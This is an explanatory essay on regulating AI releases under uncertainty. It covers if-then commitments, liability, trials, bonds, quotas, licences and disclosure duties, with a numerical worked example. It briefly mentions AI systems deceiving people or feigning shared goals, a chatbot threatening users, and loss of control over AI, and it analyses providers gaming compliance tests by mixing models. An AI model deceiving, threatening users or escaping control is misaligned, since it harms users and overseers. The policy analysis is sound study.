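Climate policy involves a similar trade-off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points may come soon. AI looks more like the second case when models change faster than researchers can study them. A regulator should then probably require safeguards immediately and continue the research while people use the model.

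### Fixing the response before the facts are known

A regulator can save time by deciding in advance how to respond to each possible result. People in AI policy call these rules if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must either have protections Y in place or delay the model.

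In the main example, the "if" is that a model could advise a malicious person without expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot do both, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

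People can accept this rule without agreeing about when, or whether, such a model will arrive. Those who think it is imminent expect the protections to take effect soon, while those who doubt it will ever come expect to pay for little more than testing. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

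Anthropic has had trouble with this approach. The company originally promised to pause development if its models reached a new level of capability before it had adequate protections. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too easy to show that the risk is high. Anthropic still added the stricter protections in May 2025, but found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

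In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its hard commitments with public goals and regular reports on risk, partly because of competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A commitment that binds only one company may achieve little when its rivals can release similar models.

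*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes a harsher criticism. If people had written such rules in 2020, the rules might have called for a pause once AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals. The post argues that models have now done these things, or nearly so, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to. But nobody made that promise, so the argument is better evidence that people get used to new risks than that written commitments fail.

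Regulators can remedy a vague threshold by tying the rule to a test result instead of to the capability itself. In the worked example, no one knows whether the model is high-danger, but everyone can apply the rule "hold the model if the test flags it". The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggests leaving a margin for error, so that protections take effect when tests show that a dangerous capability is close. It also warns that if-then commitments do not suit harms that build up through many small incidents, since there may be no single moment to act.

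### Planning for many possible futures

An if-then rule still requires someone to identify the right condition in advance. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments are bad at this. From 2008 to 2020, the UK's national risk register ranked an influenza pandemic above every other threat. But the country's preparations did not allow for a disease being spread by people without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

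One paper suggests asking which government powers and skills would be useful in many kinds of crisis, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. It takes four kinds of threat, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over an AI system, and varies three features of each to produce a range of scenarios. It then rates the capabilities a government might need in each scenario and ranks them under several decision rules. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, while another counts only the worst scenarios.

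Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. But when Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome of a crisis, containing a deployed model came first. If the agreement among the rules held up, a government could start preparing before it had decided how cautious to be. The evidence for that agreement is thin, because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and they say the ranking is tentative.

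A regulator that has no probability it trusts can apply the same idea to a single model. One way is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is how much worse off the regulator could be than if it had made the best available choice. In the worked example, this is 20 for release, 6 for hold (if the model it held back was safe) and 5 for safeguards, so the regulator would choose safeguards without needing the figure of 0.3. If it cared only about avoiding the worst possible payoff, it would choose hold. The regulator must therefore still decide how cautious to be, even when it doesn't use probabilities.

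### Building capacity and holding back on restrictions

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid most restrictions on AI for now and spend heavily on being able to impose good ones later. It recommends that governments collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire far more technical experts, and help companies protect their models from theft.

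The argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years. The second is that nobody can yet say what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. The third is that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. The fourth is that governments need years to build the ability to provide that oversight, so they can't wait until the need is obvious.

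Winter and Bullock argue against detailed early rules largely by citing history. The US Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

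They also reject leaving AI to the market, because an unprepared government that suddenly has to act may do so harshly and badly. Gathering information takes little effort by comparison. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

One worry is that regulators with more power will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their proposals provide information rather than the power to forbid things, and that elected bodies should supervise the regulators. They also left out broader emergency powers because governments could abuse them.

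The value of information in the worked example supports much of this plan, but it doesn't support delaying restrictions regardless of the risk. Unconditional release is the best policy only while the chance of high danger is below 1/6. Winter and Bullock start by observing that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which amounts to assuming a fairly low risk. Someone who initially puts the chance of high danger at 0.3 could support all their proposals for building capacity and still want safeguards today.

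### Whether to demand evidence first

Researchers and policymakers also disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it restricts developers at all. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal" policy, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both and argues that setting the standard too high favours inaction.

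Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and a good safety record can hide the risk of a rare disaster, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

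The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tobacco companies were denying evidence that existed, whereas for some AI risks the evidence does not exist yet. By 1965, the year of the quoted congressional testimony, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

Their general point holds up better, and the worked example supports it. If the regulator may restrict a model only when high danger is more likely than not, it has to allow release when the probability of high danger is 0.3. It then expects to lose 1.8, whereas safeguards would have gained it 0.6. The opposite standard also loses value. A 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and for safety protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A regulator that applied that test at 0.3 would hold the model and give up the 0.6.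 In this example, demanding proof of danger loses 2.4 relative to using safeguards, four times as much as demanding proof of safety, but the ratio depends entirely on the invented payoffs.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures.

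The other side has since moved in the same direction. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) write that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to look for ways to generate it faster. This answers the objection that putting evidence first means waiting, but it leaves open what to do about a model that is ready for release before the evidence arrives.

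### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

Winter and Bullock advise the US government to make binding decisions "under as little uncertainty as possible". This is good advice for a single decision-maker, who can only gain from free information, but it can be bad advice when several parties need to agree, because one of them may learn that it is going to lose and refuse.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) develops this argument for the period before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. It draws a comparison with insurance against lightning, where a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes.

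The main example involves the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a lead that gives it 10,000 units of resources and leaves the other with 1. Both are averse to risk because each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to their satisfaction. Each side therefore values a coin toss between 10,000 and 1 the same as a guaranteed 100. If they agreed to share the 10,000, giving each side 100 would make both as well off as they would be without a deal, and there would be 9,800 left to divide.

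If one side's chance of winning rises to 99%, it will insist on about 9,120 units, and the surplus falls to 879. A deal is still possible, but it is very lopsided. On average, the surplus shrinks as the two sides learn more, because it falls more when the odds move towards certainty than it rises when they move back towards even. In this model, the two sides should therefore agree as early as they can.

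The philosophical idea behind this is the veil of ignorance, which John Harsanyi and John Rawls used to ask what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their place in it. Countries and companies are never that ignorant, but if they are unsure enough about who will come out ahead, they have a selfish reason to care how a rule treats the loser.

The same thing can happen with a release rule, even when nobody is averse to risk. Before the imperfect test in the worked example, the developer expects 6.9 from a rule that releases unflagged models and holds flagged ones, because 69% of models pass and each of those earns it 10. It expects only 6.7 from safeguards without a test. The public and the regulator also prefer the testing rule. But if the test flags the model, the developer gets nothing under the rule and would much prefer safeguards, which would earn it about 6.2.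 Disclosing the test result can therefore destroy an agreement that everyone would have accepted beforehand.

Forethought's paper acknowledges that people may commit to early deals before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold them for very little, which left a few insiders with enormous fortunes. An early deal could make a mistake like that permanent. The paper suggests protections such as testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, limiting how much of their future resources they can commit, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when they were made. Forethought concedes that none of these protections would always work and that they would also block some good deals.

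Enforcement may be the bigger difficulty. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's shorter version of the paper, pointed out that powerful parties have often broken agreements once they no longer needed them. Forethought suggests that AI systems might monitor or enforce a treaty, but nobody has tested this between rival powers.

Both objections are weaker for an ordinary law on AI releases, since courts can enforce it against a company and a legislature can repeal it if it turns out badly. But because the law can be repealed, a developer whose model is flagged can lobby for repeal. A fixed review date would help if it is far enough away that no developer can predict, when it accepts the rule, how its own models will fare by then.

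## Choosing a policy when the developer knows more than the regulator

Now suppose the developer in the worked example has tested its model thoroughly and knows whether it is low-danger or high-danger. The regulator and the public still know only that the chance of high danger is 0.3. If the regulator could see the result, it would release a low-danger model and hold a high-danger one, for an expected payoff of 4.2.

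The regulator could ask the developer whether its model's danger is high or low. But a developer with a high-danger model gains 10 if it answers "low" and nothing if it answers "high", so it answers "low". The regulator then hears "low" from every developer and releases every model, for an expected payoff of −1.8. It would do better to ignore the answers and require safeguards from every developer, for an expected payoff of 0.6.

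Treating an honest developer more leniently doesn't help much. If the regulator promises safeguards instead of a hold to a developer that admits to high danger, the developer still gets 6 for admitting it and 10 for lying, so it lies. Both kinds of developer like release best, then safeguards, then hold, so both will give whichever answer leads to the more lenient policy.

A flat fee for unconditional release would make matters worse. A low-danger developer would pay up to 3 to avoid safeguards, and a high-danger developer up to 4, because its safeguards cost more. At a fee of 3.5, the low-danger developer would therefore use safeguards, while the high-danger developer would pay to release its model without them. Unless the low-danger developer can prove its result, the regulator needs a charge that falls more heavily on developers whose models are dangerous.

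### Charging developers for harm

A regulator can charge a developer an amount equal to the harm the developer does to others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Guerreiro and colleagues study two versions for AI. The developer pays the first after the harm has happened, as a form of liability, and the second in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects.

The model has one developer, N identical households and two periods. The developer charges the highest price users will pay. In the first period, it can release its AI system to all households or test it on some of them, which may reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, it releases the system fully or withdraws it.

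Suppose each user is worth 10 to the developer, after allowing for any harm the system does to that user. Each user also causes harm to 99 households and the developer, and everyone expects this harm to be 0.05 for each of them. Society then gains 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5 from each user. Under liability, the developer pays 4.95 in damages and suffers 0.05 itself, so it also gains 5. Because its profit equals the net benefit to society, it makes the socially best choices about both testing and release.

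Now suppose that society expects a harm of 0.2 per person while the developer still expects 0.05.

| Per user | By the developer's belief | By society's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 10 |
| Harm to 99 households, which the developer must pay for | −4.95 | −19.8 |
| Harm to the developer | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| Total | +5 | −10 |

The developer expects to make 5 per user and releases the system, although society expects to lose 10. If society is right, the developer will pay 19.8 per user in damages and regret its decision, but only after the harm has happened. Release breaks even at an expected harm of 0.1, so liability leads to the wrong decision whenever the developer's estimate is below 0.1 and society's is above it.

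The regulator could instead use its own estimate to charge 19.8 per user in advance, which would stop this release. To reproduce society's calculation exactly, it would have to add 0.15 for the harm that the developer wrongly expects to escape, and it would need to know what the developer believes to work out that figure.

An error of 0.15 hardly matters, but hidden beliefs cause more trouble in the first period. An optimistic developer overestimates the chance that a trial will end in a profitable release, so it wants too many users in the trial. The regulator can discourage this with a tax on each trial user, but developers with different beliefs will choose different trial sizes under the same tax. At best, the regulator can set a rate that suits them on average. In the second period the tax works even with hidden beliefs, because the regulator can set it to zero for a system that seems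 beneficial and take all the revenue from one that seems harmful.

### Requiring a test before approval

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can avoid the problem by limiting the number of users directly. If society's estimate of the benefits exceeds its estimate of the harm, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it permits a trial with a cap on the number of users, and then either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

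This policy produces the outcome the regulator would choose if it ran the company. The proof relies on developers being at least as optimistic as society. Every developer then wants at least as many trial users as the regulator does, so they all stop at the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

The right size for a trial depends on what the regulator can learn from it. In the model, a trial with m users produces information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which the trial is certain to produce information and α is between 0 and 1. Each extra user therefore raises this probability by less than the one before.

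In the same illustration, suppose that a successful trial would change society's estimate of the harm per person from 0.2 to either 0.04 or 0.36, with equal probability. If the estimate fell to 0.04, each user would be worth 10 − 4 = 6 to society. If it rose to 0.36, the regulator would withdraw the system. A successful trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 per household, or 297 for all 99. If κ is 33, α is 0.5 and the two periods count equally, the best trial has about 7 users. Society expects to lose 70 during the trial but has a 46% chance of gaining information worth 297, so its expected net gain is about 67. A ban would gain nothing. Releasing the system to all 99 households at once would lose 990 in the first period for the same later gain of 297.

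Testing and approval also work when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it does. Suppose the developer now agrees with society about the risk, but a court can take no more than its revenue of 10 per user. If the harm turns out to be 0.04 per person, the developer pays 3.96. If the harm is 0.36, it owes 35.64 but pays only 10. It expects to pay 6.98 and to suffer 0.2 of the harm itself, which leaves an expected gain of 2.82 per user. It would therefore release a system that both it and society expect to do more harm than good.

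The case for approval gets stronger if users don't notice what a system does to them. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of people who rely on a chatbot because it saves effort now and overlook its effect on their memory. Such users will pay more than the system is worth to them, which gives the developer another reason to release it too widely.

### What the approval result assumes

In this model, the developer's private information is its opinion. Guerreiro and colleagues write that extracting hidden information from a developer is not their central problem, and they assume that everyone sees the trial's results. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer that has already run a test and is hiding the result. A regulator can still require a new public test. In the worked example, the imperfect test described earlier would be worth 2.58 to the regulator whatever the developer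 already knew, as long as the developer could not rig it.

The theorem also uses society's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the developer is right about the risk and society is wrong, the "best" policy holds back a useful product. The theorem assumes that neither side learns from the other's disagreement, which seems too strong for a developer whose engineers have worked on the system for a year.

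If nobody can reverse a release, the model has no second period and a trial has no value. The regulator should then allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. The model also leaves out any fixed cost of testing and competition between developers.

The taxes that fail are proportional to the number of users. An appendix describes another tax that does as well as approval by taking all the revenue of a developer that chooses the wrong number of users. But that tax amounts to a limit on users enforced by a heavy fine, and the regulator needs the same knowledge to set it as to use approval.

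Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, mostly agree with them, and can be made to pay for harm. They favour testing and approval when developers and regulators disagree a lot, or when courts would struggle to trace harm to a particular model. They think this helps explain why the United States has leaned towards liability and the European Union towards testing.

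Financial regulators have tried something similar to the trial stage since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms can test products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since copied it. But *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds little evidence on whether sandboxes are good policy. Existing studies suggest that sandboxes benefit the firms that take part, but do not show whether anyone else gains from the resulting products. The case for trials of AI systems therefore rests mostly on theory.

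### Letting developers choose from a menu

When the developer is hiding evidence, as in the worked example, a regulator can sometimes infer it from the developer's choices. The classic analysis is *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), by David Baron and Roger Myerson. A regulator wants to control a monopoly's price but doesn't know its costs, and the firm would exaggerate them to justify a higher price. In Baron and Myerson's solution, the regulator publishes a list of prices, each paired with a subsidy, and lets the firm pick one. The regulator designs the list so that a firm with low costs makes the most profit by choosing a low price.

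To get an honest report, the regulator must let a low-cost firm keep some extra profit, since otherwise the firm would pretend to have high costs. To limit that profit, the regulator lets a firm that reports high costs charge a higher price than it would allow if it knew the firm's costs. A firm sells less at the higher price, so a low-cost firm gains less by pretending.

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a newspaper article from March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer applies this reasoning to AI companies. He argues that regulators usually can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that companies take advantage of this. *WSJ Opinion*, a short summary of the article, describes a menu with two tracks. On the first, a company faces lighter rules but gives a certified auditor full access. On the second, it can keep its secrets but is strictly liable for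 harm, with penalties set at the full social cost. A safe company has little to fear from the auditor and chooses the first track, while a risky one chooses the second.

Both tracks are harder on a risky company than on a safe one, so the menu works only if the risky company would rather face liability than an audit. It also leaves the most dangerous companies on the liability track, which depends on their ability to pay.

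The worked example can use a simpler menu. The regulator lets the developer choose between safeguards and unconditional release with a bond of 12. The bond is a deposit that the developer loses if its model causes a specified kind of serious incident. Suppose that such an incident has a probability of 0.5 if the model is high-danger and 0.1 if it is low-danger.

| Developer's model | Release with a bond of 12 | Safeguards |
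|---|---|---|
| Low-danger | 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 8.8 | 7 |
| High-danger | 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 | 6 |

The low-danger developer takes the bond and the high-danger developer takes the safeguards, so the regulator gets each model into the right category without having to believe anyone. The expected payoffs are:

- Developer: 0.7 × 8.8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.96
- Public: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3.0
- Regulator: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2.7

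These figures leave out the gain to whoever receives the lost bonds. All three parties do better than they would if the regulator required safeguards for every model, which would give them 6.7, 1.6 and 0.6.

Any bond between 8 and 30 would separate the two developers. Below 8, the high-danger developer would rather release and risk losing the bond, and above 30, the low-danger developer would rather accept safeguards. The lower limit matters more in practice. If the developer can pay only 6, a high-danger developer expects 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 from release and 6 from safeguards, so it chooses release. The low-danger developer also chooses release, so the regulator gets −1.8 again and would have done better to offer no choice.

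### How a menu can fail even if the developer can pay

*WSJ Opinion* points out that some companies, such as start-ups that are still learning about their systems, don't know how risky those systems are. In the worked example, a developer that has run no tests puts its chance of losing the bond at 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. It expects 7.36 from release with the bond and 6.7 from safeguards, so it chooses release even though the regulator would want safeguards.

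Raising the bond to 19 would fix this, because a developer would then prefer release only if it put the chance of high danger below 1/6, which is the regulator's own cut-off. A developer with partial evidence would make the same choice as a regulator with the same evidence. The regulator can calculate this bond only because it knows the developer's payoffs and the odds of an incident.

Optimism is harder to deal with. A developer with a high-danger model will risk the bond of 12 if it thinks the chance of losing the bond is below 1/3, when the true chance is 0.5. Like liability, a bond can therefore fail to deter a developer that underestimates its risk.

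The menu also works only if the developer trusts the regulator to honor a choice of safeguards. Choosing safeguards reveals that the developer's model is high-danger. The regulator then expects −5 from safeguards and 0 from holding the model back, so it is tempted to withdraw the offer. The public expects −4 from safeguards and would support the withdrawal. A developer that foresees this will choose release with the bond, because it gets 4 from that and 0 from being held back.

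A regulator could remove that temptation by offering only two options, release with a bond above 20 or no release. A high-danger developer would expect to lose money by releasing its model, so it would withhold it, and the regulator would earn the full 4.2. But the developer has to be able to post a much larger bond, and an untested developer would still choose release at any bond up to about 45.

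### Limits that don't depend on the developer's beliefs

To design a menu, a regulator has to know a good deal about the developer. Without that knowledge, the regulator may be better off limiting how widely the developer can deploy its technology.

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard comparison of two ways to regulate an activity. A regulator can tax the activity and let firms decide how much to do, or fix the amount. Firms know their costs and the regulator doesn't, so a tax lets them use what they know, but a tax set at the wrong level makes them do too much or too little. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that fixing the quantity is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because small errors in the price then cause large swings in quantity.

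A fixed limit on an AI system's scale is safer than a tax if the harm from the last user grows faster with scale than the profit from the last user shrinks. In the simplest version of Weitzman's model, if that harm grows twice as fast as the profit shrinks, a tax misses the best scale by twice as much as a limit does, and the loss is four times as large because it grows with the square of the error. A limit is therefore safer when serious harm sets in abruptly as the system spreads, and a tax is safer when harm builds up slowly and the profit from the last user falls quickly.

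Weitzman assumes that the regulator knows what kind of information the firm has. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) drop this assumption in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their model, a developer irreversibly scales up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The developer may learn privately as it goes, but the regulator doesn't know whether it will, how quickly, or what it will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that gives the regulator the best result in the worst case.

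The policy that gives the regulator the best guarantee is an entry fee, followed by no further tax up to a hard quota. The developer may learn nothing, so no policy can guarantee the regulator more than it would get from an uninformed developer. The quota guarantees at least that much. If the developer does learn something and stops early because it has grown pessimistic, the regulator, which is always more cautious, would have wanted to stop too. Otherwise, the developer continues to the quota, just as an uninformed developer would. Either way, the developer's learning can't leave the regulator worse off.

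The policy sets no tax below the quota because a tax that rises along the way could make a developer stop when the regulator would want it to continue. The fee equals an uninformed developer's entire expected gain from reaching the quota, so such a developer is just willing to take part. A developer that expects to learn something is at least as willing.

The quota has to be hard because of a pattern that Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which a developer becomes more confident for good reason but still expands too soon. Suppose the chance of high danger starts at 0.3, and a high-danger model has a 20% chance of causing a visible incident each quarter. Over four quarters without an incident, the chance of high danger falls to 0.26, 0.22, 0.18 and then 0.15. The regulator in the worked example would want to wait until the end of the fourth quarter, when the chance first falls below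 1/6, before allowing unconditional release. A developer willing to take more risk might expand after the first.

Under softer rules, such as a constant tax on each step, this kind of learning can lead to unlimited losses. In a 2025 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo use this result to answer Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that companies make AI safe by releasing it gradually and learning from experience. They reply that a little learning can be worse than none.

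A hard quota also stops a developer that has excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't distinguish its confidence from confidence based on weak evidence. The regulator can address this by adjusting the quota as it learns more, so its own expertise is valuable. The 2025 version proves that, whatever the developer learns, such a quota does at least as well as any other rule that has the same guarantee and doesn't alternate between taxing and rewarding further progress.

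It also shows that the regulator would be tempted to change the rule later under the bond, but not under the quota. A developer might stop early, hoping the regulator will offer it better terms to resume. But under the quota, a developer that stops reveals that the regulator should want it to stop too, so the regulator has no reason to offer better terms.

These rules do not use damages. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave them out because the harm may become clear only in the distant future and a company may not be able to pay for it. They find that limited payments after the event would reduce the conflict between developer and regulator but not remove it.

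### Adding time to the limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed speed limits in 2026 that extend the quota to cases where people also learn by waiting. A developer may go more slowly than the limit allows so that it can stay small if bad news arrives. They prove that the regulator also gains when a developer does this. A developer's private information can therefore make it more cautious than the limit requires, but never less.

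The proof assumes that the developer's payoff rises and falls with society's, even if the developer bears less of the harm or takes more of the gains. The developer in the worked example doesn't fit this assumption, because it earns 10 from release whether or not the model is dangerous. It would always go as fast as the limit allowed. The regulator would then do as well as it could with its own information, but would gain nothing from what the developer knows.

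In the worked example, a regulator that relies only on its own information requires safeguards for every model and gets 0.6, compared with 2.7 from the menu. But this uniform rule still works if the developer is optimistic or short of money, so a regulator that knows little about a developer's finances and beliefs should probably prefer it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a speed limit can give better laws or safety research time to make a technology safer, and that their results still hold when it does. They do not say where the limits should be or who should set them. They also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful models was premature.

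### Passing a test by mixing models

Bonds, trials and quotas all eventually depend on measuring what a model does, and a developer that knows more than the regulator may be able to manipulate the measurements. Singh and colleagues propose a scheme of entry fees and licences meant to keep non-compliant providers out of the market, and they work out which requirements a regulator can enforce with it.

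Suppose a regulator requires an AI service to err in no more than 10% of cases in each of two groups of people. A provider has two models, and neither complies.

| Service | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 16% | No |
| Model 2 | 16% | 2% | No |
| Each model answers half the queries at random | 9% | 9% | Yes |

The provider passes by choosing between its two models at random for each query, without having improved either one. The regulator cannot refuse this mixture without also refusing a provider whose single model has a 9% error rate in both groups, because both providers would produce exactly the same evidence.

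The general result is that a scheme can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one if and only if the non-compliant patterns of evidence form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any random mixture of two failing patterns also fails. Closed means that a pattern also fails if there are failing patterns arbitrarily close to it. Statisticians call a closed, convex set of probability distributions a credal set.

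A limit on an average passes this test. If two models both have an average error rate above 10%, so does any mixture of them. But checklists usually fail it. A provider is non-compliant if it misses any item on the list, but it may be able to comply by combining models that miss different items. This is awkward for regulators, since much of AI regulation consists of checklists.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation in which a regulator prohibits three patterns of results and a provider mixes the three equally. If the regulator compares the mixture with each prohibited pattern separately, it finds no match and grants the provider a valuable licence. If the regulator also prohibits every mixture of the three, it doesn't grant the licence, and the provider stays out.

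Another experiment tested a licence on image models that classify birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background instead of the bird. The regulator charged an entry fee of 15 and capped the value of a licence at 250. A model trained to rely less on backgrounds earned the full 250 as evidence accumulated, while an ordinary model never earned back its fee. The regulator had specified the prohibited patterns in advance as a convex set.

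When the non-compliant set is not convex, a regulator can prohibit all the mixtures as well, which shuts out some honest providers, or replace the requirement with one it can enforce, such as a limit on the average error across the groups. In the example above, both failing models have an average error of 9% if the groups are equally large, so a limit of 10% on the average would allow both even without mixing. A limit of 8% would exclude them, but it would also exclude the honest provider whose model has a 9% error rate in each group.

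The theorem applies to providers that know how their models will perform and won't pay for a licence if they expect to lose money on it. An overconfident provider might pay the fee anyway, and the scheme has no other way to keep it out of the market.

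## How a disclosure duty changes the acceptable policies

Bonds, trials and licences all reveal a developer's private information indirectly. A government can also impose a disclosure duty, which legally requires developers to report what they know about a model's capabilities. To see the most such a duty could achieve, suppose every developer obeys it and the evidence is verifiable, meaning that a developer could withhold it but not fake it.

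The duty lets a regulator act on facts it could not see before. It also changes which policies people will agree to.

### The acceptable set, state by state

In the worked example, the fallback is hold, and a policy is in the acceptable set if every party expects a payoff of at least 0 from it. The table lists the payoffs of the developer, the public and the regulator, in that order.

| What everyone knows | Release | Safeguards | Acceptable set |
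|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of high danger is 0.3 | 10, −1.8, −1.8 | 6.7, 1.6, 0.6 | Safeguards, hold |
| The model is low-danger | 10, 6, 6 | 7, 4, 3 | Release, safeguards, hold |
| The model is high-danger | 10, −20, −20 | 6, −4, −5 | Hold |

Without disclosure, the public and the regulator reject release, and everyone accepts safeguards. This is true even if the developer privately knows the danger level, because safeguards give it either 7 or 6, and both are better for it than 0.

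Disclosure widens the set of acceptable policies if the model is low-danger, because the public no longer has to worry about losing 20. If the model is high-danger, disclosure narrows the set, because the public accepted safeguards when it thought it would probably gain 4 but won't accept a certain loss of 4.

The duty also lets the regulator enforce the rule "release if low, hold if high", which it could not base on developers' unsupported answers. Under this rule, the developer expects 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, and the public and the regulator each expect 4.2. All three do better than under uniform safeguards. The developer would still prefer the menu with a bond of 12, which gave it 7.96, but the public and the regulator would prefer the disclosure rule because the menu gave them only 3.0 and 2.7.

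### Who favours the duty before anyone knows

Suppose a legislature debates the duty before the developer has trained its model, when nobody knows the danger level and everyone puts the chance of high danger at p. If the duty passes, the developer expects 10(1 − p). If it fails, the regulator uses the earlier cut-offs. It chooses release when p is below 1/6, which gives the developer 10, safeguards when p is from 1/6 to 3/8, which give an expected 7 − p, and hold when p is higher, which gives 0.

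| Chance of high danger | Policy without the duty | Developer, without → with | Public, without → with | Regulator, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Release | 10 → 9 | 3.4 → 5.4 | 3.4 → 5.4 |
| 0.30 | Safeguards | 6.7 → 7.0 | 1.6 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 4.2 |
| 0.35 | Safeguards | 6.65 → 6.5 | 1.2 → 3.9 | 0.2 → 3.9 |
| 0.50 | Hold | 0 → 5 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 |

The disclosure duty never makes the public or the regulator worse off, whatever p is. Both like release best for a low-danger model and hold best for a high-danger one, and the duty leads to those outcomes.

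As p rises, disclosure switches three times between hurting and helping the developer. Below 1/6, the developer could have released the model anyway, so disclosure can only hurt it. Between 1/6 and 3/8, disclosure frees a low-danger model from safeguards, which is worth 3 to the developer, but stops a high-danger model that would have earned it 6. In this range, the developer gains on average if 3(1 − p) > 6p, or p < 1/3, and loses on average from 1/3 to 3/8. Above 3/8, the regulator would have held every model, so the developer cannot lose from disclosure and gains whenever its model proves to be low-danger.

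A developer's attitude to the duty thus depends on how the regulator would treat it without evidence. A company the regulator already trusts has the most reason to object, and a company it would otherwise shut out has the most reason to agree. At 0.3, the developer gains only 0.3 from the duty, and a small change in the example would turn that gain into a loss. If safeguards cost a low-danger developer 2 instead of 3, the developer would expect 7.4 without the duty and would oppose the duty. The public's support depends much less on the numbers.

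### How information can destroy a deal

The loss of safeguards in the high-danger state is an example of the Hirshleifer effect, named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer. His 1971 paper, *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considers people who own claims to corn that pay out in different conditions and can trade them before they know which conditions will occur.

People who would share a risk beforehand have no reason to do so once they know who will lose, as with the lightning insurance described earlier. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse traders would even pay an informed outsider to keep the outcome secret until they had traded.

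The information does no such harm if it comes out after people have traded. The result also changes when people can use the information to produce more, for example by planting a crop that suits the coming weather. They then have to weigh that gain against the added risk.

Disclosing a model's danger lets the regulator choose a better policy, but it also removes a deal that all three parties would have accepted at 0.3. With safeguards on a high-danger model, the developer would gain 6, the public would lose 4, and supervision would subtract another 1, leaving a net gain of 1. The regulator and the public still turn the safeguards down because the developer gets all the benefit.

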